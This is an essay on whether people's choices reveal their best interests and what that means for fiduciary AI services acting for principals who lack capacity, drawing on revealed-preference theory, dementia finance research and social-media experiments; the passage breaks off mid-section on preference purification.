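# Whether people's behaviour reflects their best interests, and acting for people who cannot act for themselves

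## Acting for another person: the terms and the claim

A fiduciary is a person or organisation with a duty to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf. Trustees, lawyers, doctors and company directors are the usual examples. A daughter who looks after her father's bank account under a power of attorney, the legal document that lets one person manage another's affairs, is also a fiduciary. Companies now do some of this work through software, which needs some way of finding out what is good for the person it acts for. It often uses a record of what the person does. But people do not always do what is good for them, and some people cannot make certain decisions because of illness or injury.

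Suppose a retired man has worsening dementia. For thirty years he gave to one charity every December. Now he gets calls most days and sends money to every caller who asks, including charities, political campaigns, and someone claiming to be his nephew. An AI service pays his bills, moves money between his accounts, and infers what he cares about from his spending so that it can act when he gives no instruction. Over the past year it has recorded several hundred transfers to people who phoned him and no refusals. What would he want the service to learn from that?

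The amounts and dates in the ledger do not by themselves show why he gives the money. He may have grown generous with age, he may forget each gift by the next morning, or the callers may be frightening or tricking him. A service that assumed he was generous would offer to pay callers automatically to save him the trouble. If he is forgetting the gifts, or being frightened or tricked, the service should instead hold the transfers and call his daughter.

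The man is invented, but people very like him exist. Ellis, in *How elderly dementia patients are unwittingly fueling political campaigns*, reported for CNN on an 80-year-old engineer from Texas who had driven an old car and bought his clothes in thrift stores to save for retirement. As dementia took hold, he made repeated political donations online, giving away nearly half a million dollars in less than two years. He told his son that he belonged to a network of operatives in touch with Republican leaders. Fundraisers contributed to this kind of giving. Wolf, in *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising*, describes personalised text messages that badger people and donation forms with the box for a recurring gift already ticked. A donor who misses the box keeps giving, and each payment looks like another choice in the record.

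A service would probably meet such a customer before anybody knew he was ill. *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) matched American credit records to Medicare data for nearly half a million people who were at some point diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, and about two million who never were. The disease made missed payments more likely in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis. One year before diagnosis, the probability was 19.5% above its baseline, a rise of 1.5 percentage points. A rise of that size is detectable across a population but far too small to identify an individual customer.

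Generosity is not itself a symptom, either. In *Brain macrostructure correlates of financial altruism in older adults without dementia*, Fenton, Weissberger and colleagues (2026) gave $10 each to 101 people aged 53 to 83, let them send any part of it to an anonymous stranger, and compared their brain scans. Across the whole sample, people who gave away more than half did not differ from the rest in the brain regions the researchers had chosen. Among people with household incomes under $100,000, those who gave away more than half had a smaller hippocampus, a region that memory depends on, than those who kept most of the money. But this subgroup had only about fifty people, and the researchers examined it only after the main comparison showed no difference, so the result is little more than a lead to follow up.

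Existing products mostly use fixed rules. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes a service called Carefull that alerts caregivers to more than 20 kinds of financial "mistakes", including new or recurring charitable donations. Under that rule, the man's December gift could trigger an alert. Banks used to tend to leave customers' decisions alone. In KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors*, the elder abuse researcher Pamela Teaster summed up their attitude as "an adult has the capacity to make poor choices". About half of US states now let financial institutions refuse or delay suspicious transactions.

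### The terms

A *principal* is a person for whom someone or something else acts, and an *agent* is whoever or whatever does the acting. If a woman asks her neighbour to collect a parcel, she is the principal and the neighbour is the agent. Computer scientists also use "agent" for any program that acts on its own, but such a program is an agent in the older sense only when it acts for somebody.

A *fiduciary* is an agent who is legally or morally bound to serve the principal's interests with loyalty and care. Not every agent is a fiduciary, and a person who only collects a parcel for someone would hardly count. But a person who manages someone's money is one, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in *Managing Someone Else's Money* (2023), a guide for family and friends who do this. In its example, a woman called Martina worries that she will fall ill and signs a power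 of attorney naming a relative. The relative is now a fiduciary, whether the sum is large or small. In 2013 the CFPB estimated that about 22 million Americans aged 60 or older had named someone in this way.

When the agent is software, whoever runs it still owes the duties. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, use "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds the duties its operator owes. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also places the obligation on the companies that design and deploy conversational assistants. A *fiduciary AI service* is an AI system through which an operator carries out fiduciary duties to the people it serves.

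*Loyalty* means acting in the principal's interests and not putting one's own, or a third party's, ahead of them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) defines the duty in roughly this way before applying it to the developers of AI assistants. In an example from the CFPB's guide, Martina's apartment needs repairs, and her agent hires his own son and pays him with her money. This may be a conflict of interest even though the work was necessary. Conflicts can be harder to see in software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that companies routinely add their own instructions, known as a system prompt, to whatever the user types. If those instructions are secret and conflict with the user's, the company may be breaching its duty of loyalty.

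Lawyers disagree about what loyalty requires of a fiduciary when a principal's directions conflict with the principal's interests. Under the obedience model the fiduciary follows the directions, while under the best-interests model the fiduciary has more discretion and uses it for the principal's good. Benthall and Shekman adopt the best-interests model for AI because nobody's instructions to a complex system are ever complete. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. The choice of model matters a good deal for the man with dementia, since a purely obedient service would pay every caller.

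*Care* concerns competence and knowledge. A careful fiduciary finds out what she needs to know before she decides. An agent who forgets to insure Martina's house has failed her, even though he has taken nothing for himself. The duty also covers the evidence a service relies on. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that is sued because its product is addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that engagement signals what users are interested in. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a court that considered research on addiction might find it negligent to rely on that signal.

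A person's *best interests* are what is in fact best for that person, whatever he chooses or says. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* gives the case of a user who asks an assistant for tips on the best vape. He wants an answer, but vaping is probably bad for his health. That doesn't settle how the assistant should respond. The paper treats a flat refusal as a threat to the user's autonomy and argues that the fiduciary should be an adviser and not a moral authority. The similarly named *best-interests standard* is a rule about how to decide on behalf of somebody else.

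A *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that would explain a person's observed choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way of studying consumers through what they buy. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same reveals a preference for apples. The method is attractive because it needs nothing from the shopper except the purchase, but a financial record contains plenty that is not choice in any ordinary sense. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* compares the accounts of British people who had lost the ability to manage their money with those of matched customers who had not. Before an attorney took over, the first group had more frequent household bills, possibly because they forgot to turn off appliances or because incontinence gave them more laundry. A program that treated all spending as preference would wrongly record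 these bills as a preference for electricity. The same group was also slightly more likely to report fraud, and a payment to a fraudster leaves the account like any other payment.

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, also requires that the person can retain the relevant information, though a short period may be enough. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to do at least one of these things when the decision arises. The test applies to each decision separately. Somebody may be able to choose his lunch but not to decide whether to move into a care home, an example from the mental health charity Mind's guide to the Act. Similarly, the man on the telephone might have capacity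 to give $20 to his church but not to transfer $20,000.

The Act also forbids anyone to find a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, or from behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. A long list of odd transfers is therefore a reason to assess a person's capacity, but is not enough to show that they lack it. The case report *Late-Onset Erotomanic Delusions, Cognitive Impairment, and Ventriculomegaly in an Older Adult* describes a former financial consultant, trained as an economist, who sold his home and transferred roughly $200,000 while he held a fixed false belief that someone was in love with him. Screening showed cognitive impairment, and his decisions were a sharp break from a lifetime of competent management. But no one assessed his capacity at the time of the transactions, and it cannot be determined from the record.

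### The claim

Benthall and Shekman, who work at the law schools of New York University and Northwestern, make the remark at issue while surveying ways for a service to learn its principals' interests. The remark comes in their discussion of *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer a *reward function* from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for a person. The simplest of these methods assume that the person already acts in the best way to get what he values, and infer his values from his actions.

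It is easy to see what this does with the man's ledger. Treat each call as a decision of its own, with two options, and write *r* for the reward. If he always acts in the way that is best by his own lights, then every transfer on record implies

*r*(send the money) ≥ *r*(keep the money).

Several hundred calls without a refusal give several hundred inequalities in the same direction. The method assumes from the start that he acts well, so it cannot allow for the possibility that he forgot the previous call.

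Benthall and Shekman list several technical problems with the approach, including that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. They also consider how well behaviour reflects best interests, and write that one might want a fiduciary service "precisely when one is unable to act ...". They add that people in general do not always act in their best interests, because of cognitive biases.

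Cognitive biases affect everybody, so they make behaviour an imperfect guide to anyone's interests, whereas the remark about wanting a fiduciary concerns who the service's customers are. If people turn to such a service because they cannot look after themselves, they are not a random sample of the public, and a method that works tolerably well on the average person could still do badly on them. The words in parentheses raise a further problem, because someone who cannot "represent" his interests presumably cannot explain them to others either, so asking him will not make up for what his behaviour fails to show.

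Benthall and Shekman give the point a single sentence, hedged with a "might", and go on to other kinds of data. Spelled out, it becomes an argument in four steps:

1. A fiduciary must serve the principal's interests.
2. An AI service commonly learns those interests from the principal's behaviour.
3. People most want a fiduciary when they cannot act for themselves.
4. So behaviour is the weakest guide to a person's interests where the service is most wanted.

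The claim that a fiduciary must serve the principal's interests is a value claim, even where a statute has made it law. How AI services learn is a factual question that anyone with access to the systems could check. When people most want a fiduciary is also a factual question, if "want" means that they look for one. The man with dementia may not want one in that sense, since he may not know that he is ill. If "want" instead means that he would be better off with a fiduciary, the step also involves a value judgement. The conclusion is an inference that needs a premise missing from the list, namely that whatever stops people from acting in their own interests also makes their behaviour worse evidence of what those interests are.

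## When people's choices are good evidence of their interests

Whether illness makes a person's behaviour worse evidence of his interests depends partly on how good that evidence was when he was well. Economists have thought about this more than most people because they routinely treat what people buy as a sign of what makes them better off.

### From purchases to a ranking

Samuelson's theory rests on a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B. To satisfy the axiom, she must never buy B when she could afford A.

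Two purchases can be enough to show that a person's choices are inconsistent. Say a shopper spends $10 a week on coffee and tea. In January coffee costs $2 a cup and tea $1, and she buys four coffees and two teas. In February the prices swap, and she buys two coffees and four teas. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $8, so she turned it down for one she apparently liked more. No fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases.

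With three baskets, a shopper can also choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so economists later added stronger conditions that rule out such cycles. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases meets the right version of these conditions, the shopper could have been maximising some utility function, a rule that gives each basket a number.

Consistent choices need not benefit the person who makes them. Suppose a man has $100 a week and always buys ten packs of cigarettes before he buys any food. At $8 a pack he has $20 left for food, and at $9 he has $10. He always ranks baskets by the number of packs in them, up to ten, and then by the amount of food. His choices are perfectly consistent, and a utility function fits them exactly, even though he is going hungry.

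The retired man who sends money to every caller is consistent in the same way, since he never refuses. His choices look inconsistent only when the past year is compared with his thirty years of December gifts, and a revealed-preference theorist could put that difference down to a change in his tastes. The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that when choices are made at different times, inconsistency is hard to tell from changing tastes. A service that treated inconsistent choices as a sign of trouble could easily miss him.

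To judge what is good for the smoker from what he buys, we have to infer first that he wanted cigarettes more than food because he bought them first, and then that they were better for him because he wanted them more. Sometimes both the inference from choice to preference and the inference from preference to interest are sound. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) describe a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Nobody has reason to doubt that she likes chocolate or that she should have it.

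But either inference, from choice to preference or from preference to interest, can fail while the other holds. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may well be cautious but mistaken about the risk, since workers in surveys rate their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. It would therefore be wrong to infer from her choice that she likes risk. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, describes a mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. She prefers to give it away, but doing so leaves her hungrier, so her preference isn't good evidence of her interests.

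### One ranking for several jobs

The gap between preference and interest disappears if a person's interests are defined by their choices. Sen describes an observer who sees you choose *x* over *y*, declares that you prefer *x*, and then defines your utility as a number that is higher for whatever you prefer. Under these definitions you necessarily maximise your own utility as long as your choices are consistent, whether you are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a militant. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and notes that Bishop Butler was already arguing against such reasoning in the 1720s.

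Sen objects that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what ought to happen, and describe what he actually does. Sen writes that somebody with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool". A person's choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which his own welfare is only one.

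Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace the argument to a distinction between three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when someone else's suffering makes her own life worse and she relieves it partly for that reason. She acts from commitment when she does what she thinks is right even though she expects to gain nothing or to end up worse off.

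Suppose a surgeon resigns to look after her severely ill son, although she could have kept her post and paid a nurse. If she would have spent every operation worrying about him, she acts from sympathy, and resigning may well be best for her too. If she loves the work, trusts the nurse and knows she would be happier at the hospital, but resigns because she believes she owes it to him, she acts from commitment. Her revealed preference ranking puts resigning first in both cases, but it matches her welfare only in the first, and an observer who sees only the resignation cannot tell the two cases apart.

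A defender of the single ranking might answer that a mother's good includes her child's, so she has not really sacrificed anything. This is probably true of many parents. But it could hold for every parent, whatever she feels, only if it were true by definition, and then no parent could ever sacrifice anything for a child. The defender does better to give up the claim about welfare and use the ranking only to predict behaviour. That is enough for an economist estimating how many surgeons will resign next year, but not for a fiduciary, whose duty is to serve the person's interests.

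Sen's argument shows that the surgeon's payments for her son's care would be poor evidence of how much she needs to live on comfortably. It doesn't follow that a fiduciary should disregard commitments. If she later had a stroke, an agent who stopped the payments on the ground that they did nothing for her would seem disloyal. Whether keeping a commitment is itself good for the person who keeps it depends on what well-being is.

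### Choices as fallible evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that well-being does not consist in getting what one prefers, because people often care about others and often hold false beliefs. They think preferences can still be *evidence* of well-being, as a high temperature is evidence of an infection. They consider this evidence reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests. Economists could then keep using preferences without first settling what well-being is.

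Hausman later worked with three assumptions, which Hersch sets out: the person has true beliefs about her options, she is competent to judge what is good for her, and she aims her choice at her own good. Hersch illustrates them with a drink laced with arsenic. Someone who meets all three conditions won't drink it. Someone who doesn't know what arsenic is might, and so might someone in such despair that she misjudges whether dying would be good for her. A third person might drink it knowingly, as the only way to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions contains arsenic. She makes no mistake, but because she isn't aiming at her own good, her choice is not evidence that the drink is good for her.

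These conditions help supply the premise missing from the four-step argument, because people need agents for different reasons. A woman in hospital with a broken hip needs somebody to pay her bills because she can't get to the bank. She still knows her options and judges them as well as ever, so her past payments remain a fair guide for her agent. The man with dementia may mistake the caller for his nephew, and may no longer be able to judge how much he can spare. Behaviour is worse evidence when whatever stops a person from acting also damages their beliefs or judgement, as dementia often does.

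His December gifts are good evidence of what he cared about, because he made them in good health and presumably knew what he was doing. They are much weaker evidence of what made his own life go well, since he made them for other people's benefit.

Somebody still has to decide whether a person judges her own good competently, and that seems to require a view of what her good is. Hausman relies on platitudes, which are claims almost everybody accepts, such as that enjoyment adds to a person's well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch warns that where a platitude already settles what is good for someone, there is no need to look at her choices. He prefers a more charitable reading, in which observers use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation where people choose well. They can then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton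 and polyester for school uniforms.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or in some other sense the best evidence of it. These standards differ, because a bank record might be the best evidence an agent has and still be much too weak to justify selling someone's house. Testing reliability would also require comparing people's preferences with an independent measure of how well their lives are going, and any such measure brings back some of the philosophy that Hausman and McPherson hoped to avoid.

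Hersch also argues that platitudes support other measures just as well as they support choices. Most people are decent judges of how satisfied they are with their lives, so surveys of life satisfaction count as evidence too. When the measures conflict, the evidential view gives no reason to favour choices. His best example is a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman of colonoscopy patients, who reported their pain during the procedure. Their later preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated much better (0.67) with the average of their pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. So a patient may prefer a longer procedure with more pain in total if the pain tails off at the end. Her doctor then has to decide whether to go by what she prefers afterwards or by what she felt at the time.

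Surveys can also be unreliable. In one experiment Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. He accepts that there may be other reasons to follow preferences, such as respect for autonomy, but these don't show that preferences measure well-being any better.

Sarch and Hersch show that nobody has established how far to trust choices when the conditions hold. They give no reason to trust choices made when the conditions fail, and that part of the view matters most for an agent acting for someone with dementia.

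### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues define a person's *normative preference* as the preference that represents her actual interests, and list five circumstances in which it is likely to differ from her revealed preference: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that weigh the present against the future.

When a choice is complex, people tend to put it off or take the simplest option. At the end of 2005 there were 8,454 mutual funds in the United States, far more than anyone could compare. In company retirement plans, every ten additional funds offered was associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the share of employees who joined. Two firms then offered employees who hadn't joined a single ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments. Participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though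 the employees had as many options as before.

People learn from experience to avoid some mistakes, as when paying a late fee teaches them to return a rented video on time. But nobody learns how much to save for retirement by retiring several times, and people don't seem to learn much from others' disasters. The bankruptcies of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out retirement accounts full of company stock, yet workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings in their own employers.

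Funds that track the S&P 500 offer essentially the same investment, yet their fees vary by a factor of about ten, and differences in customer service don't explain the gap. Beshears and colleagues attribute part of investors' willingness to pay high fees to effective branding. They are less concerned about people who buy Coke but prefer Pepsi in a blind tasting, since the Coke bottle itself may give them pleasure.

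This evidence comes mostly from ordinary workers and consumers. The man with dementia would probably choose less well than they would, for several reasons. If he forgets each gift by the next morning, he can't learn from it, however often he gives. The callers are unusually aggressive marketers. Pre-ticked donation forms also make his later gifts passive choices.

The strongest numbers concern passive choice, and they come from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed what happened to new employees who did nothing. When employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they started. When the company enrolled them automatically and left them free to opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%. Laibson (2010), in *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*,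 a lecture by one of the same economists, gives rounded figures for a typical firm after one year:

| What the worker has to do | Share enrolled after a year |
|---|---|
| Opt in | 40% |
| Opt in by ticking a box on a simplified form | 50% |
| Choose yes or no | 70% |
| Opt out | 90% |

Laibson asks his audience which of these is the normative preference. Suppose that the workers under each system are alike, and that anyone who would opt in would also stay in if the company enrolled her. Then the figures imply that about 40% want to join enough to act on it, about 10% want to stay out enough to act on it, and the other half keep whichever default the company sets. For that half, enrolment is hardly evidence of what they prefer, and even weaker evidence of what is in their interest.

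The 70% figure may seem like good evidence of people's interests, because that system requires everyone to decide. At one company, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they would join the savings plan and, if so, how much they would save. They chose savings rates that employees under the ordinary opt-in system took about three years to reach. This suggests that many of the opt-in employees had wanted to save more but kept putting it off.

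Still, a worker who has to decide within a month can decide badly. Three of the four companies in the earlier comparison matched a large part of what employees saved, so many who stayed out were turning down money. Even so, someone with heavy credit card debt or overdue rent might have been right to stay out. None of the four percentages measures how many workers would be better off joining. An agent acting for a worker would need to know her debts, her wages and what her employer adds.

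Laibson says that empirical evidence alone can't settle what people's normative preferences are. In his model, requiring workers to choose works best when they are well informed, prone to procrastinate and different enough from one another that no single default suits them. Otherwise a good default does better. So forcing a decision on someone who doesn't understand it is unlikely to reveal what is good for her.

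### Now against later

Choices over time raise an odder difficulty, because one person can reveal two opposite rankings of the same two things. The standard model of *present bias* gives every reward that comes later than today a reduced weight, *b*, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version the weight is the same for tomorrow as for next year:

value = today's reward + *b* × (sum of all later rewards).

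Suppose someone multiplies the value of any future reward by *b* = 0.7. If she is offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, the 110 is worth 0.7 × 110 = 77 to her, so she takes the 100. If she is offered the same choice a month in advance, both rewards are in the future and get the reduced weight, so she prefers the 110.

| When she decides | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110, a day later | What she picks |
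|---|---|---|---|
| On the day | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| A month before | 70 | 77 | 110 |

She plans to wait but changes her mind when the day comes. With these amounts, anyone whose *b* is below about 0.91 (100 divided by 110) will do the same.

Beshears and colleagues describe a similar case, an unpleasant task that takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. With *b* at one half, the task looks worth doing in advance, since −2 + 3 = 1, but on the day it looks like a loss, since −4 + 3 = −1. A person with these preferences will keep planning the task and never do it unless something binds her to the plan.

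Laibson lists several rankings that could represent her interests, including the one she holds at a distance, one that weights every period equally, and one that discounts only for the chance of dying first. In practice they are nearly the same, and they match the planner's ranking. A decent argument for that ranking is that a month afterwards she would also rank the 110 above the 100, so she prefers the 100 only when she can have it immediately.

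But the woman who takes the 100 is the same person as the planner, and siding with the planner is a value judgement that her choices alone can't justify. Laibson also mentions treating her at each moment as a separate agent and asking what would leave none of them worse off, but that doesn't pick out a single best choice.

Even when people are consistently impatient, their impatience may not be strong evidence of their interests. Household saving suggests that people discount the future at around 5% a year. The risk of dying before a benefit arrives would explain little of this at age 40, when an American's yearly chance of dying was about 0.2% in the mid-1990s. Beshears and colleagues cite economists, going back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, who doubted that a benefit matters less merely because it comes later.

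A service that only had records of her taking the 100 would classify her as an impatient customer. To detect the reversal, it would also need a record of a choice she made in advance.

### Experiments on social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set out to observe both kinds of choice in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and assigned each of two treatments at random.

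One treatment tested for habit by paying participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. So a person's use this week partly reflects her use last month, and we can't count each evening she spends on an app as a separate decision that she likes it.

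The other treatment tested for self-control problems. Participants could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. In most cases, they couldn't immediately override them. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People without a self-control problem would have little reason to pay for limits on their own phone use.

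Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is much more than the 22 minutes because habit compounds the effect. The figure depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were also volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. When the researchers reweighted the sample to better represent the country's population, the estimate went up.

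Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, break down the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phone use, roughly 42% of participants wanted no change and roughly 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A service that assumed everyone really wanted 31% less screen time would be wrong about most of them.

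People can use something too much and still be better off having it. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

Those dollar estimates rest on people's choices, so researchers have also paid people to stop using social media and then asked how they felt. In an early study, people deactivated Facebook for four weeks, and an index of their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 US election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app,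 according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks. Here's What Researchers Found*. The researchers paid about 27% of them to stay off for six weeks, while the control group stayed off for only the first week.

People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations, relative to the controls, on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which according to NDTV did not hold up under stricter statistical tests. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. People spent much of the freed time on other apps, so the experiment in large part compares Facebook with those apps.

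*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four newer experiments with more than 870 young adults. Researchers told some of them to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day, and their mental health did not improve. But the vast majority went over the limit, so the experiments are much better evidence about the effect of telling people to cut down than about the effect of cutting down. The results therefore don't clearly contradict *Digital Addiction*, whose participants chose their own limits and had phones that enforced them.

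*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction (2026)* applied the deactivation design to AI and found both effects named in its title. It recruited 625 people and paid those in the treatment group $80, at $40 a week, if they complied with the deactivation. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as that of deactivating Facebook.

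Together, the experiments suggest that usage data are partial evidence of people's interests. By the model's estimate, about two-thirds of social media use would remain if people had no trouble with self-control, so the time they spend does partly reflect what they want. But people also feel slightly better after weeks away from an app they would otherwise open every day. The best evidence that they overuse it also comes from their choices, specifically the limits they set in advance.

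### When an apparent mistake is reasonable

Observers can be too quick to call a puzzling choice a mistake. Suppose an employee hasn't changed her pension contribution for a year. She may be procrastinating, or she may be waiting for a quiet week. In Laibson's model, the effort of dealing with the paperwork varies from one period to the next, so even a person with no present bias has a reason to wait until it is low. An observer who saw only the delay could not be sure which explanation was right.

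Inconsistent choices are also weak evidence of error. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts classical models of utility with revealed-preference theory. In the classical models, a person has an aim, such as pleasure, and an observer can judge her choices by how well they serve it. In revealed-preference theory, her preference ranking is only a formal description of her choices, so there is no outside aim by which to call her irrational when they are inconsistent. Sen later gave the example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of several but leaves the last one for somebody else. She chooses an apple over nothing in one case and nothing over an apple in the other because she is being polite.

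Risk can produce exactly the same choices as present bias. In the earlier example, a man with no present bias would show the same reversal if he thought any promise of later payment had only a 70% chance of being kept. Choosing between 100 today and 110 tomorrow, he compares a certain 100 with an expected 77 and takes the 100. Choosing a month ahead, he compares two promises with expected values of 70 and 77 and picks the 110. If people have often let him down, his doubts may be well founded, and an agent who locked his money away to correct his impatience would be making a mistake.

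When people's choices are poor evidence of their interests, the reason is often that they had few options. A woman without a car who buys her food at an expensive corner shop may be doing the best she can within walking distance. Someone who saw only her bank statement might think she doesn't mind high prices. If an AI service that could have groceries delivered learned this as her preference, it would keep buying from the corner shop even though she no longer needed to shop within walking distance.

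In all these cases the reply defends the person's good sense, and it should make an agent slower to overrule her. It is less help to a service that wants to infer her interests from a ledger, because the service still has to find out about the paperwork, the broken promises or the missing car. The reply also has limits. A man who pays a caller because he believes a threat may be acting sensibly given that belief, but cost, risk and a lack of options do not explain why a man pays when he has forgotten that he paid the same caller yesterday.

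## What a person's best interests are

An agent can't call the man's second payment a mistake without some idea of what would have been better for him. Philosophers use *well-being*, or welfare, to mean whatever is good for a person in itself. Money doesn't count, because it is good for him only through what it buys and the worries it prevents. The four main accounts of well-being differ in ways that matter a great deal for people who can't explain what they want.

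### Four accounts and three people

*Hedonism* is the view that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, and pain the only thing bad. A hedonist would judge how well someone's life is going by adding up that person's pleasures, counting how strong each is and how long it lasts, and subtracting the pains.

According to *actual-desire* theories, a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she actually wants. A preference counts as satisfied when the preferred thing happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction (Fumagalli, 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). So if a mother wants her estranged son to be safe, his safety is good for her even if she never hears of it.

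*Informed-desire* theories count only the desires a person would have if she were informed and reasoning well. Fumagalli distinguishes a modest version, which counts the preferences she can form with accurate information and careful judgement, from an ideal version, which counts those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Both versions count what the improved person would want for her actual self. For example, a man who knew everything would not need French lessons, but he might well want them for his actual self, who is moving to Lyon.

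On an *objective-list* theory, certain things benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Health, education and friendship are common entries.

The four accounts agree that a broken leg is bad for almost anyone, but they agree less about a man of fifty who smokes a pack a day, knows what it does to his lungs and has tried three times to quit. A hedonist has to weigh the pleasure of smoking against withdrawal and later illness. At fifty the balance probably favours quitting, though at ninety it might not. An actual-desire theorist finds two conflicting desires, and if she measures their strength by what the man does, the desire to smoke is stronger. More information would hardly change his desires, since he already knows the risks. He lacks self-control, so an informed-desire theory favours quitting only if reasoning well includes self-control. An objective-list theory that includes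 health also favours quitting, although one that includes enjoyment as well counts the pleasure of smoking as a benefit.

Another example is a woman who gave up a law practice to live alone in a hut, where she eats one plain meal a day and is content. A hedonist who counts only bodily pleasures will think her life rather poor, but one who also counts quiet contentment may think she is doing better than her former law partners. She has nearly everything she wants, so by the actual-desire account she is doing very well, but so is a woman who grew up with nothing and learned not to hope for more. An informed-desire theorist can tell them apart, because the lawyer knows what she gave up. A list theorist may say that the lawyer is missing something important, such as friendship, even if she has thought about it for years and disagrees. Many people find it hard to believe that something could be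 good for her if no amount of reflection would make her care about it.

The third person is a man with advanced dementia who no longer recognises his daughter or follows a conversation. When a nurse plays dance-band records, he hums, taps the table and stops fretting. This is an easy case for a hedonist, and a fairly easy one for a list theorist who includes enjoyment, though achievement and education are now out of the man's reach. He protests when the record stops, so he presumably wants it to continue, and an actual-desire theorist can count that desire. But the man has no desires about whether to have an operation on his heart valve.

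The informed-desire account is the hardest to apply to him, because a version of him who was informed and reasoned well would not have dementia. Say he used to play the cello in an orchestra and despised dance bands. The cellist might want his future self to have the records because they cheer him up, or he might find it humiliating. Which of the two a surrogate should listen to is a question about the standards for surrogates. But the informed-desire account gives no answer until someone decides how much of the cellist's tastes and values the informed version of him would have.

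The evidential view, which avoids choosing among these accounts, is less useful for a man who has few preferences left to interpret.

### Purifying preferences

Many economists have kept preferences as their measure of welfare but tried to correct them, by reconstructing what a person would have chosen without errors caused by limited attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this *preference purification*.

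An experiment from 1990 shows why a repair seems necessary. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then asked at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong.

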